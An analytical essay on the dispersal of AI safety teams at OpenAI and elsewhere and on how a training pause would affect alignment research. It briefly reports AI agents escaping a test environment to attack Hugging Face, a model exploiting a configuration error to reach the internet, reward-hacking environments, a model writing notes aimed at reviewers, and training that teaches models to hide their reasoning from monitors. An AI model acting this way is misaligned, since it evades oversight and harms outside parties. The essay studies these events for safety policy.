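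According to AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023), Leike said that most of OpenAI's previous alignment team had joined Superalignment. They had already worked together on training models with human feedback and on using AI to help people evaluate other AI. Superalignment lasted only ten months. Some of its partnerships were older than that, but others must have been very new.

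Sutskever and Leike both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Dissolves Key Safety Team After Chief Scientist's Exit* (2024) reports that the company told Bloomberg it was integrating the group more deeply across its research to help it achieve its safety goals. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe and beneficial AGI, Fortune (2024) reported that week. But Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune later reported that the team never received the 20% of computing power it was promised.

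If Leike is right, the team's research was suffering before anybody left. The shortage of computing power would then partly explain both its members' decision to leave and any fall in their output after May 2024. Economists avoid this problem by studying sudden deaths, but there is no way to avoid it here.

Many of the people reassigned within OpenAI later left the company. Fortune (2024) reported that Jan Hendrik Kirchner, Collin Burns, Jeffrey Wu and several other safety researchers had left by August 2024, as had John Schulman, another of the company's founders. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned in April, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at OpenAI had fallen from about 30 to about 16. He thought that people were giving up individually.

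Kokotajlo's figure is one former employee's estimate, and it covers more than Superalignment. It also can't show that the reorganisation made people leave, since the same disagreements may have caused both the departures and the dissolution. It does suggest that offering every member of a team another job doesn't guarantee they will stay.

### AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment

Miles Brundage, who led the AGI Readiness team, resigned in October 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team and moved its members to other groups. Brundage said he wanted to publish more freely and to work on AI policy from outside the industry. He also wrote that neither OpenAI nor any other leading developer was ready for AGI. OpenAI said it supported his decision to continue his policy research elsewhere. Critics grouped the team's closure with the earlier dissolution of Superalignment and the removal of Aleksander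 Madry from a senior safety post in July 2024.

A company that dissolves a team can later hire people to do some of the same work. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI recruited Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, to lead a new policy team. Nothing indicates that this team took over AGI Readiness's work. If it did, its members would have had to learn from scratch whom in the company to ask about each subject.

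*OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI described the purpose of its small Mission Alignment team as ensuring that AI systems are "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". In practice the team seems to have spent much of its time explaining the company's mission to employees and the public. OpenAI presented the team's disbanding as a routine reorganisation and confirmed that the members had new roles. Joshua Achiam, the team's leader, became the company's "chief futurist".

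By August he had left OpenAI altogether, according to a Financial Times report that ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team* (2026) summarises.

Both teams mostly produced advice and explanation, which leave little public trace. If Brundage's former colleagues gave worse advice after they separated, outsiders would probably never find out. The two cases add to the record of what OpenAI did, but they are almost useless for estimating how much team-specific capital was lost.

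### A merger and a disputed dissolution

In late 2023 OpenAI divided its safety work by type of model. Safety Systems dealt with misuse of existing models and products, while Superalignment worked on future models, according to Kommersant's *Глава отдела безопасности OpenAI покинул компанию*. Safety Systems outlasted Superalignment, but in July 2026 the chief research officer, Mark Chen, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, the new vice-president of research and safety.

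Johannes Heidecke, who had been at OpenAI since 2021 and had led Safety Systems for two years, was leaving, and Saachi Jain became interim head. Stan (2026) points out in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* that OpenAI had put its safety organisation under a research leader for the second time in less than two years.

Such a merger can help safety researchers work closely with the people who train the models, as they need to, but someone responsible for research progress may be reluctant to delay it. Neither consideration has much to do with team-specific capital. If six researchers get a new vice-president but keep their desks, projects and colleagues, all 15 ties between them survive. The departure of Heidecke, whose work had included both alignment methods and tests for dangerous capabilities, did cut some ties, but only those between him and his colleagues.

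The Preparedness case concerns how a team divides its knowledge. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded the team at the end of July. The team had assessed whether models posed catastrophic risks and designed ways to contain them. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that senior staff in existing teams took over its work, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity, and that nobody appeared to have lost a job. OpenAI reportedly disbanded the team to streamline the company before selling shares to the public (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI Reportedly Disbanded Its Preparedness Team As Part Of A 'Streamlining' Process*).

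OpenAI then denied disbanding the team. It said it had strong research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and self-improving AI, all of whom reported to Jain. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report. Constantin notes that neither side disputes the division of responsibilities, so they may disagree mainly about whether people divided in this way still count as a team.

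Constantin's main criticism, that no single team now has the whole picture, is a worry about transactive memory. Suppose a biologist notices that a new model is unusually good at planning laboratory work, and a security specialist notices that it sometimes conceals what it is doing. If they attend the same weekly meeting, they will probably put the two observations together. If they work in different teams, one of them has to realise that the other would want to know. But Jain might make that connection for them, and specialists who sit with other specialists may notice things they would have missed before. There is no way to tell which effect is larger without an account from inside OpenAI.

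In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The reported dissolution came weeks later, so it can't have caused the attack. In November, California sued OpenAI over what the state's attorney general called 80 incidents of lost control and a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Kommersant reports that an OpenAI spokesperson attributed the incidents to inadequate measures for detecting misaligned behaviour, and to models improving faster than the company expected. Breaking up teams may have contributed to the inadequate detection, but nobody has shown that it did.

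No further dissolution of an OpenAI safety team seems to have come to light by December 2026.

### The authors of one Superalignment paper

People who wrote a paper together are easier to track than the members of a team, because their names are public. Superalignment's best-known paper is *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, which Burns and eleven colleagues released in December 2023. It addresses a problem that will arise if people have to supervise AI systems that understand more than they do.

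Since no such system was available, the researchers used a small model in place of the human supervisor and a large one in place of the superhuman AI. They trained the small model on a task, had it label new examples, and trained the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They then calculated

performance gap recovered = (large model's score − small model's score) ÷ (best possible score − small model's score)

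where the best possible score is what the large model achieves when it trains on correct labels. If the small model scores 60%, the large model trained on its labels scores 75%, and the best possible score is 80%, the large model has recovered 15 ÷ 20, or 75%, of the gap. When a model of about GPT-2's ability supervised GPT-4 on language tasks, the best method brought GPT-4 close to the level of GPT-3.5. The results were much worse when the task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer.

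Five months later the team no longer existed. The table lists each author's last position that can be established with reasonable confidence from public announcements and papers. For several authors that information dates from 2024 or 2025, so they may have moved since.

| Author | After the paper |
|---|---|
| Jan Leike | Left in May 2024 and joined Anthropic, a rival AI developer |
| Collin Burns and Jan Hendrik Kirchner | Left by August 2024 and joined Anthropic |
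| Jeffrey Wu | Left by August 2024 |
| Ilya Sutskever | Left in May 2024 and co-founded Safe Superintelligence |
| Leopold Aschenbrenner | Dismissed in April 2024, then started an investment fund |
| Pavel Izmailov | Dismissed in April 2024, later took a university post |
| Bowen Baker, Leo Gao and Manas Joglekar | Still publishing from OpenAI in 2025 |
| Yining Chen and Adrien Ecoffet | Unclear |

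Two of the twelve had gone before OpenAI dissolved the team. OpenAI dismissed Aschenbrenner over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*.

Twelve people form 66 pairs. The three known to have joined Anthropic form three pairs with a shared employer, and the three known to have stayed at OpenAI form another three. The true number may be higher because some authors' positions are uncertain, but confidentiality agreements clearly restrict what most of the pairs can share with each other. Some pairs, though, may hardly have worked together.

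Several of the authors published together again. Gao, Sutskever, Leike and Wu co-wrote *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (June 2024), about finding interpretable features inside a model. Kirchner, Chen and Leike co-wrote *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (July 2024), about training models to give answers that people can check. But these papers came out within weeks of the team's end and must describe work done before the team ended, like the papers that appeared in the year after a star scientist's death.

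Later joint papers are better evidence that partnerships survived. Burns and Leike both worked on *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) at Anthropic, and Baker and Gao both worked on *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025) at OpenAI. Each pair shared an employer, which fits the pattern among inventors whose firms went bankrupt, who could continue a partnership most easily if they joined the same new firm.

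The line of research continued at Anthropic. When Leike joined in May 2024, he announced that his new team would work on weak-to-strong generalisation, among other things. *Unsupervised Elicitation* has the same goal but uses a different method. A model generates its own labels by searching for mutually consistent answers, so training does not depend on a supervisor who may understand less than the model does. Most of the researchers on this paper had not worked on the 2023 one, so Burns and Leike evidently continued the work with new colleagues. University researchers also took up the original experiment, which they could repeat with small, freely available models.

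At OpenAI, this line of research is much less visible. The authors who stayed turned largely to other questions, such as whether one can catch a model misbehaving by reading the reasoning it writes down before it answers. OpenAI has since called this kind of monitoring a core part of its research. The change resembles what happened in the life sciences, where the collaborators of a star scientist who had died often kept publishing, but on other topics. It may not have been a loss, though, because models that reason in writing became available only in late 2024, and a team that had stayed together might well have moved to the same subject.

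None of this shows how much the authors would have achieved if Superalignment had survived. Suppose they had written six joint papers in the year before May 2024 and two in the year after. The drop of four might be due to lost teamwork, but Anthropic and OpenAI might also have become more secretive, or the authors might have switched to projects that take longer. An increase would be ambiguous too, because Leike and his colleagues may have had more computing power at Anthropic, which could have hidden a real loss from separation.

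### Three dismissals in October 2026

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. They were not a formal team, but their case is closer to dispersal than any reassignment is, because they lost access to the company's models and staff in one afternoon. They and their supporters have also said publicly what they think was lost, which hardly anyone has done for the dissolved teams.

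OpenAI suspected three of its safety researchers of passing details of its model designs to a safety researcher outside the company, partly through disappearing messages, Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports. The company said they had violated its rules on sensitive information, and ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes its phrase "breach of trust". The three deny wrongdoing and believe OpenAI dismissed them for raising safety concerns, which OpenAI denies. Its statement, which ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026) prints in full, also praised their contributions and called the outcome deeply sad.

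Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, while METR investigated the attack on Hugging Face. His successor can read the correspondence but will not know which of METR's questions were hard to answer, or how much each side trusted the other. Some of that knowledge was useful only in dealings between Korbak and his contacts at METR. Wang and Balesni had worked on the same efforts to open OpenAI to outside scrutiny.

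thezvi, in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, collects reactions from people outside the company. One commentator, Nathan Calvin, noted that Korbak and Balesni were the lead authors of an influential paper on monitoring the written reasoning of AI models, and called their departure terrible at a time when such monitoring was becoming harder. Another credited the three with central roles in the METR investigation, a petition to slow AI development and a proposed monitoring standard for the whole industry. These are tributes from sympathetic observers. They describe three valuable people, which is mostly a matter of person-specific capital, and the three can continue to use that capital elsewhere, perhaps even together.

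The researchers' statements are mainly about the colleagues they left behind. In a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, they wrote that the company's communication about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They also argued that developers can't build advanced AI safely unless researchers can work closely with one another and with independent experts, and trust each other, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). If they are right, the dismissals damaged ties between people who still work together. A researcher who worries about losing her job over a candid message will share her half-finished ideas with fewer people, even if nobody else leaves her team.

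OpenAI rejects this account and says that its staff debate safety every day. The company can also argue that trust had already broken down, and that a team whose members leak secrets can't share them freely either. No survey or count of internal discussions is available to settle this. Kommersant reports that David Robinson, who worked on safety at OpenAI and resigned after the dismissals, also cited problems with the company's culture in an essay for The Atlantic. But two or three departures are a poor sample of a large workforce.

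Outside assessors may soon be able to preserve some of what an OpenAI safety team knows if the company reorganises again. OpenAI's agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire promise them access to unfinished models, source code, training data and the company's researchers. The assessors could tell a new team what the previous one had found. They are less likely to know which experiments the previous team had abandoned and why, unless someone thinks to tell them.

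### The group that founded Anthropic

Researchers left Superalignment one at a time or in twos and threes, but an earlier group had left OpenAI largely together. Around the end of 2020, Dario Amodei, the vice-president of research, resigned along with his sister Daniela Amodei and several colleagues, and in 2021 they founded Anthropic. They disagreed with OpenAI's direction and wanted to build a company that gave more weight to safety. In May 2021 they announced they had raised $124 million.

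Six of Anthropic's founders had helped write the 2020 paper that introduced GPT-3, OpenAI's largest language model at the time: Dario Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Benjamin Mann and Sam McCandlish. After leaving OpenAI, all six worked together again on *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, which Anthropic released in December 2021. Another founder, Chris Olah, had studied the inner workings of image-recognition models at OpenAI. By the end of 2021, he and his colleagues at Anthropic had published a study that applied the same approach to language models.

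Anthropic's founders left OpenAI together and were producing alignment research within a year, even though they had to leave OpenAI's models and code behind and build their own. This would be expected if they had brought valuable team-specific capital with them. But they also had a great deal of money, chose when to leave and who would come, and soon hired many others. They had been unusually successful before they left, as teams that move together often are. Groups that leave to start a company and then fail rarely attract this much attention, so Anthropic is a biased example of what such departures achieve.

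Leike's move to Anthropic in 2024 falls somewhere between the two patterns. He joined a company that already did alignment research, and Burns, Kirchner and others from the Superalignment team followed within months. They had lost most of that team, but they had a few familiar colleagues, money, powerful models and permission to continue. Sutskever started a company with new partners and had fewer of his old colleagues around him. His company has published very little, so outsiders cannot compare how he and Leike fared.

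## What a pause would do to small alignment teams

OpenAI dissolved its Superalignment team while it was developing more capable models, and when it paused some of its training in 2026, it announced no job cuts. Alignment teams can therefore break up without a pause and may stay together during one. The danger from a pause depends on whether researchers keep their pay, colleagues and access to models while training stops.

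### The training pauses of 2026

After its AI agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then checked each project before letting it resume. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) adds that the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and put its largest planned run on hold. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding it for successful attempts at a task. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that the company had shifted resources towards safety.

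In September a research model exploited a configuration error to reach the internet, and OpenAI paused training again. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* counted this as the second pause in three months. The pause also covered the company's internal use of its frontier models and ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reports that OpenAI decided to keep its most capable models off the internet during training until it has better safeguards. The company dismissed three safety researchers on the day training resumed, citing a breach of its information rules, not the pause.

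Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide security drive that began in early April and took priority over other work, including research, where necessary. About 150 product engineers switched to security, reliability and privacy, and some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its earlier work, and most had done so by early summer. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported these reassignments together with the pauses that followed the summer's security incidents, although the reassignments came before the pauses.

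Also in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its RL environments (the tasks its models practise on) for about a month. After the incidents, it paused the riskier environments for several weeks.

These measures interrupted people's projects without permanently separating them from their colleagues. A researcher who spends three months on security and then returns to the same team has probably lost very little team-specific capital. Some alignment work stopped, though. OpenAI said it was moving safety and alignment projects to its new secure systems first, which implies that some had been waiting.

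The freeze also helped alignment work. Anthropic had been producing RL environments faster than it could check them, so during the freeze it asked the people responsible for each environment to test and repair it. They flagged more than 10% of the environments in use for faults such as tasks on which a model could earn its reward by cheating. Other staff rebuilt the software that ran the environments. If the people who had built these environments had already left, others would have had to work out what each one was meant to teach.

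### How a long halt could scatter a team

Both companies chose when to stop and expected to start again within weeks. A government-imposed halt of a year or more could disperse teams in several ways.

One way a pause could break up small alignment teams is by reducing developers' revenue. A developer could still sell its existing models and would save the cost of training new ones, so a pause would not necessarily ruin it. But its investors have probably paid for growth, and a company that expects years without a new model may cut its research staff. Alignment teams produce little that it can sell. The pressure would be greatest on a company that paused alone, because its customers could switch to rivals with newer models.

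A team can also disperse without anyone losing a job. If a pause leaves a team of six researchers with no new model to test, their employer may move them to six product groups. OpenAI's past reorganisations show how easily a company can do this, and how many people then leave.

Rules about access could have a similar effect. A halt might forbid only the training of new models, or it might also restrict the use of the most capable existing ones, as OpenAI's September pause did. Researchers who can't run the models they study will eventually look for other topics or employers.

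Finally, researchers may resign in protest. Scott Alexander's *Against SURA* (2026) describes a growing view that employees who worry about AI risk should leave the leading companies, even if they work on alignment. If alignment researchers follow this advice one at a time, their teams will disperse whether or not any company pauses.

Nobody knows how long an imposed halt would last. In the podcast episode *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies is a real job now*, Rob Wiblin criticises a leaked draft of a federal bill that he says Anthropic circulated. Under the draft, an order to stop training would expire after 45 days, and the government would have to prove its whole case again to renew it. No sensible employer would break up a team over 45 days. But a series of renewals could do more harm than a single halt of the same total length, because researchers would not know whether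 to wait or take another job.

At the other extreme, Alexander hopes for a global pause lasting decades, longer than most research teams stay together. A long pause remains hypothetical. After the American midterm elections of November 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #85* reported that some newly elected progressives favour measures such as a pause, but that it was unclear whether these had wider support. In early December, Mowshowitz was still reviewing new frontier models in *AI #197*, along with a second essay by Dario Amodei on how to pace AI development.

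### Arguments for and against pausing

People who disagree about pausing also disagree about whether it would help alignment research. Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, defends a version in which one company stops training more capable models and moves the staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. The company resumes training if no other company follows. He argues that this kind of pause is less disruptive than one negotiated among many companies because a single company can define it around its existing teams.

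Alexander also wants a global pause, during which people could do alignment research, but he thinks it will probably not happen. If it doesn't, he wants the most careful companies to be ahead, so that they can stop just before building superintelligence and use their lead to work on alignment. They could then study very advanced AI systems, and they would need good alignment teams to do it. He therefore opposes what he calls SURA ("Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness"), the position that these companies should stop alone and their employees should quit.

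The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) that extreme forms of this position could damage Alexander's fallback plan, but that reasonable forms would probably help even that plan. He also thinks people who resign and explain why make a pause more likely. In *How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (2026), Herd and cousin_it treat alignment research and slowing AI as two uses for the same limited money and effort. They began with different views and each persuaded the other on many points.

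None of these writers seems to argue that a pause would destroy knowledge that only an intact team has. Irving comes closest, since he would build the pause around existing teams, but he would do so to disrupt a company's work less. Alexander wants good teams in the right companies, by which he could just mean able people. Someone may have made the argument elsewhere.

### An illustrative estimate

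A pause gives a team more time before anyone needs its results. It may also leave the team less productive when training resumes. A simple formula compares the two effects:

net gain = T × p − d × R

T is the length of the pause in years, and p is the share of their normal output that the team's members maintain during it. After the pause, their output is lower by a proportion d for R years, where R counts only the years of rebuilding before the research is needed. The result is in team-years, where one team-year is the intact team's normal output for a year.

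For a two-year pause followed by four years at a loss of 15%:

break-even p = 0.15 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.3

with p = 0.8: 2 × 0.8 − 0.15 × 4 = +1.0

with p = 0.2: 2 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 4 = −0.2

The value of 0.8 might describe six researchers who lose their jobs but quickly find alignment jobs with different employers, while 0.2 might describe a team whose members mostly take unrelated work and return two years later. If a company keeps the whole team together, d should be about zero, and any useful work during the pause is a gain.

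The 15% figure is the drop in inventors' citation-weighted patents eight years after a co-inventor died. There is no comparable figure for alignment researchers, and applying this one to them involves several guesses. The drop was smaller in the first four years, the period that matters here, though partly because patents take time. A death also differs from a dispersal in ways that could make the figure too high or too low. Even for team-dependent inventors at bankrupt firms, the estimated loss was 6% or 26%, depending on the statistical model.

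It therefore makes sense to vary d a lot. The table keeps T at 2 and R at 4.

| Loss afterwards (d) | Break-even p | Net gain with p = 0.8 | Net gain with p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +1.6 | +0.4 |
| 0.05 | 0.1 | +1.4 | +0.2 |
| 0.15 | 0.3 | +1.0 | −0.2 |
| 0.30 | 0.6 | +0.4 | −0.8 |
| 0.50 | 1.0 | −0.4 | −1.6 |

A team that maintains most of its output benefits from the pause unless d is above 0.4, which is higher than any estimate in the studies of inventors. Raising p from 0.2 to 0.8 adds 1.2 team-years regardless of d, while cutting d from 0.15 to zero adds 0.6. On these numbers, whether the researchers continue alignment work matters more than whether they do it together.

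The formula also assumes a constant loss for all R years. If output starts 15% lower and recovers evenly over four years, the average loss is 7.5% and the break-even p falls to 0.15.

### When the pause is short or the race continues

In this example, a team dispersed by a pause loses 0.6 team-years, however short the pause is. The pause has to last more than seven months to offset that loss, even if everybody works at full speed throughout. A 45-day order adds at most 0.12 team-years, which is too little to offset a dispersal, but it is also unlikely to cause one. In a ten-year pause, p would only have to exceed 0.06 to offset the loss. The worst case is therefore a pause of medium length, perhaps six months to two years, which is long enough to scatter people but too short to offset the loss.

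The example also assumes that a two-year pause gives everyone two more years before they need the research. That is reasonable if all developers stop. If only one company stops and its rivals continue, the deadline may hardly move. Let s be the number of years by which the pause really postpones it. The formula becomes

net gain = s − T × (1 − p) − d × R

which is the same as before when s equals T. With p = 0.8 and the other values unchanged, a two-year pause that gains only one year gives

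1 − 2 × 0.2 − 0.15 × 4 = 0

If it gains no time, the result is −1.0. This supports Alexander's worry about companies that stop alone. It also supports Irving's conditions, because a company that keeps its teams and resumes when nobody follows has d near zero and a small T.

Alexander's other point, that alignment research is worth more when it uses very advanced AI, affects p. Suppose research on today's models is half as useful. Then a team that works at 80% of its normal rate during the pause produces 40% of its normal value, and the gain falls from 1.0 to 0.2 team-years. So how much researchers can learn from today's models may matter more than anything about the teams.

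R is uncertain too. Mowshowitz's *AI #194* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo's baseline scenario has AI systems rapidly improving themselves in 2027, and that Paul Christiano sees a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6–12 months". Mowshowitz thinks people have shortened their forecasts too much. If Kokotajlo and Christiano are right and training resumes only a year before the research is needed, R is 1 and the loss from dispersal falls to 0.15 team-years, because there is less time in which to be unproductive. But each team-year would then matter more, and a shortfall in the last year might be impossible to make up.

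### What could make the loss smaller

Alignment teams are young. Superalignment lasted ten months, and Anthropic has existed only since 2021. Older partnerships between inventors seemed to be worth more, so partnerships of one or two years may have less to lose than the average suggests. But the typical pair of inventors had a single joint patent from years before, while the members of an alignment team may talk every day. Two years of daily work could easily create more team-specific capital than six years of occasional contact.

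Published code and findings also help preserve a team's knowledge. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool in which AI agents create test environments to audit other models. Someone who helped build it can keep using it at a university or a rival company, and so can people who never met the original team. The blog also reports some results that would be easy to leave out, such as a failed attempt to train models to reason about malicious tasks without detection. But much of what a company team writes depends on internal software that outsiders can't run.

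Former teammates can keep a partnership going by working remotely, even if this strengthens it less than working side by side. Getting their employers' permission may be harder than setting up the calls. Rival companies can allow some joint work, since Anthropic and OpenAI assessed the alignment of each other's models in 2025. But such work could replace a team only if the companies extended it beyond formal evaluations to half-finished ideas.

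AI systems could take over some of a missing colleague's work. In August 2026, Anthropic published a paper on AI systems that do alignment research. OpenAI has used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments, and the agents found previously unknown software vulnerabilities. A theorist who has lost her engineer might get a good deal of help from such agents.

It is unclear how far this would go. An agent's escape from a secure environment clearly shows that it found a weakness, but judging whether a research idea deserves another month is much harder. In *AI #194*, Mowshowitz also mentions a finding that GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading model that autumn, underperforms on safety research tasks. And a halt might take away the AI helpers and the human ones at the same time, since OpenAI's September pause stopped internal use of its frontier models.

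AI systems may be more dependable as record keepers. When an agent runs an experiment, its instructions, code and results are usually saved, even if the experiment fails. A new team could search these records without knowing which former member to ask. But the records would normally belong to the employer, and they would not include what the researchers said over lunch about why they had stopped believing in the idea.

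### What could make the loss larger

No study measures what happens when a research team loses every tie at once. With no group left to keep up the old habits, the loss could be much more than 15%.

Replacements may also be scarce. If a halt covered every developer, the employers most likely to want alignment researchers would all be under pressure at once. Outsiders might eventually enter the field. They did so in the life sciences after a leading scientist died, but they took about five years to make up for the missing work, which is longer than the four years of rebuilding in the example.

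Knowledge of unpublished failures is probably the most easily lost. In February 2026, Anthropic noticed that a model in training was leaving notes to "the reviewer" in its code, even in tasks that didn't mention a reviewer. The habit had spread from other tasks that did. Anthropic undid three days of training and changed the environments. It described the episode publicly in August, but most such observations are presumably never shared outside the company.

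In a similar case, a researcher who noticed the strange notes might need a colleague who remembers which tasks mention a reviewer. If the two had moved to different companies, they might never find the cause.

Code can't fully replace the people who wrote it. Anthropic discovered that some of its training runs had accidentally used the model's written reasoning, which can teach a model to hide what it is thinking. It traced the problem to several faulty settings and found other issues in code that had become messy over time. If a company can lose track of its own software while the people who built it are still there, newcomers who inherit it will probably do worse.

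These considerations don't point clearly to a higher or lower figure than 15%. Short partnerships and good records could bring the loss close to zero, while losing all ties in a field with few employers could plausibly double it. Even at that doubled figure (d = 0.30), a two-year pause would help a team that maintained more than 60% of its output.

### Old teams and the rise of deep learning

Losing a team's shared habits could even help if those habits suit an earlier stage of the field. Machine learning changed abruptly after 2012, when AlexNet, a neural network for recognising images, did far better than older methods. In *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, Bao, Lu and Li (2026) followed 5,359 researchers who had published at one of the field's two leading conferences in the decade before 2013, and examined how they fared over the next ten years.

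For each year, Bao and colleagues used a language model to compare a researcher's new papers with that person's earlier ones. They called the similarity "persistence" and measured it from 0 to 100. They also measured "team age", the average number of earlier conference papers the researcher had written with each of that year's coauthors. For example, a researcher who had previously written zero, two and four papers with her three coauthors has a team age of 2.

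Researchers in older teams changed direction less. For a researcher with four coauthors of average standing, the coefficients imply that one more previous joint paper goes with a persistence score about 1.7 points higher. After deep learning arrived, persistent researchers published more papers, but others cited those papers less. Each 10 points of persistence lowered a paper's citation rank among that year's conference papers by about 1.8 percentile points. This penalty was close to zero until 2015 and then grew.

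Papers by long-standing teams also received fewer citations. With persistence held constant, one more earlier paper together was associated with a citation rank about 3.5 percentile points lower. Bao and colleagues interpret this as consistent with long-standing teams adapting less successfully.

The evidence for that interpretation is rather weak. Bao and colleagues estimated a single effect of team age for all twenty years, so they can't show that old teams did worse after deep learning arrived than they had done before. Nor does reluctance to change topic explain much of the gap. Multiplying the two estimates gives

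1.7 × 0.18 ≈ 0.3 percentile points

compared with the 3.5 that remain when persistence is held constant. Perhaps old partners simply write more routine papers together in any period.

The results for productivity are also mixed. In one model, team age was not clearly related to the number of papers. In another, researchers with up to three coauthors published fewer papers when their teams were older, while those with four or more published more. All of these are associations, since researchers choose both their topics and their partners. When Bao and colleagues matched 926 pairs of similar researchers, the more persistent ones again published more, but the difference in citations could have been due to chance.

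The study does suggest how successful teams adapted. Just after 2012, the people who published at these conferences had unusually experienced teams, perhaps because they had already been working on neural networks. In the following years they took on a growing share of new coauthors and kept many of them, without giving up all their old partners. An alignment team that has become set in its ways could likewise hire a newcomer without losing any of the 15 ties among its six original members.

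If AI systems soon do much of the experimental work, some of alignment teams' shared knowledge may lose its value, and a break-up could help people start afresh. With d at −0.05, even the team that kept only 20% of its output during the pause would end up 0.6 team-years ahead. This possibility is a reason not to count on a large loss from dispersal, but it doesn't justify breaking teams up, because hiring new people is a gentler way to get the same benefit.

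### Keeping teams together through a halt

The most direct remedy is to go on paying the whole team. Suppose a funder pays six researchers for the two years of a halt, and they work together at 80% of their normal rate. With no loss afterwards, the halt gains 1.6 team-years. If the same money supports them separately in six institutions, each might produce 15% less during the halt as well as after it:

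2 × 0.8 × 0.85 − 0.15 × 4 = 0.76

Funding them as a team is therefore worth about 0.84 team-years more than funding them separately. Without any funding, if most of them took unrelated jobs, the result would be −0.2. So more than half the benefit of the funding comes from letting people continue in alignment at all, and the rest comes from keeping them together.

When a company pauses by choice, it can provide this money itself, as Irving proposes. A government that imposes a halt would have to make developers provide the money or pay it itself, and it should announce which before the halt begins. Staff at the Department of Agriculture's research agencies had less than four months' notice of the move to Kansas City, and a large share left. The money should cover junior members too, since they seem to lose the most when a team breaks up. It could also pay for one or two newcomers per team,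 given how machine-learning researchers adapted.

If the employer can't keep the team, another organisation could hire it as a group. Inventors' teams survived best when an industrial company bought their bankrupt employer, but there may be no such buyer if a halt covers the whole industry. A university, a government institute or a nonprofit would be a more likely host. The team would also need its code and experimental records, which its old employer owns. A law imposing a halt could require developers to license these to the new host and waive any clause that stops colleagues from moving together.

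The researchers would need models to study, but a halt on training need not stop research on existing ones. OpenAI's decision to restore safety and alignment projects first is a useful precedent. Exempting this research carries some risk, because the attack on Hugging Face began in a test environment. Anthropic now asks outside organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to use an isolated environment and a monitor that can stop a run. A team at a new host could work under similar rules, although a small nonprofit would probably need help paying for them. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the model use it covers.

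Keeping written records takes the least work of any protection, and the records are useful even if every other measure fails. The team should write them in the first weeks of a halt, while its members can still correct one another. A short guide to who is good at what would help new colleagues, as similar information helped strangers in the radio experiments. A list of abandoned ideas would probably be more valuable, with the reason for stopping each one, how sure the team was, and any doubts about the data. If the whole team spends two weeks on these records, that is about 0.04 team-years of work. The records would save the same amount if they reduced the later loss from 15% to 14% for four years, or by one fifteenth.
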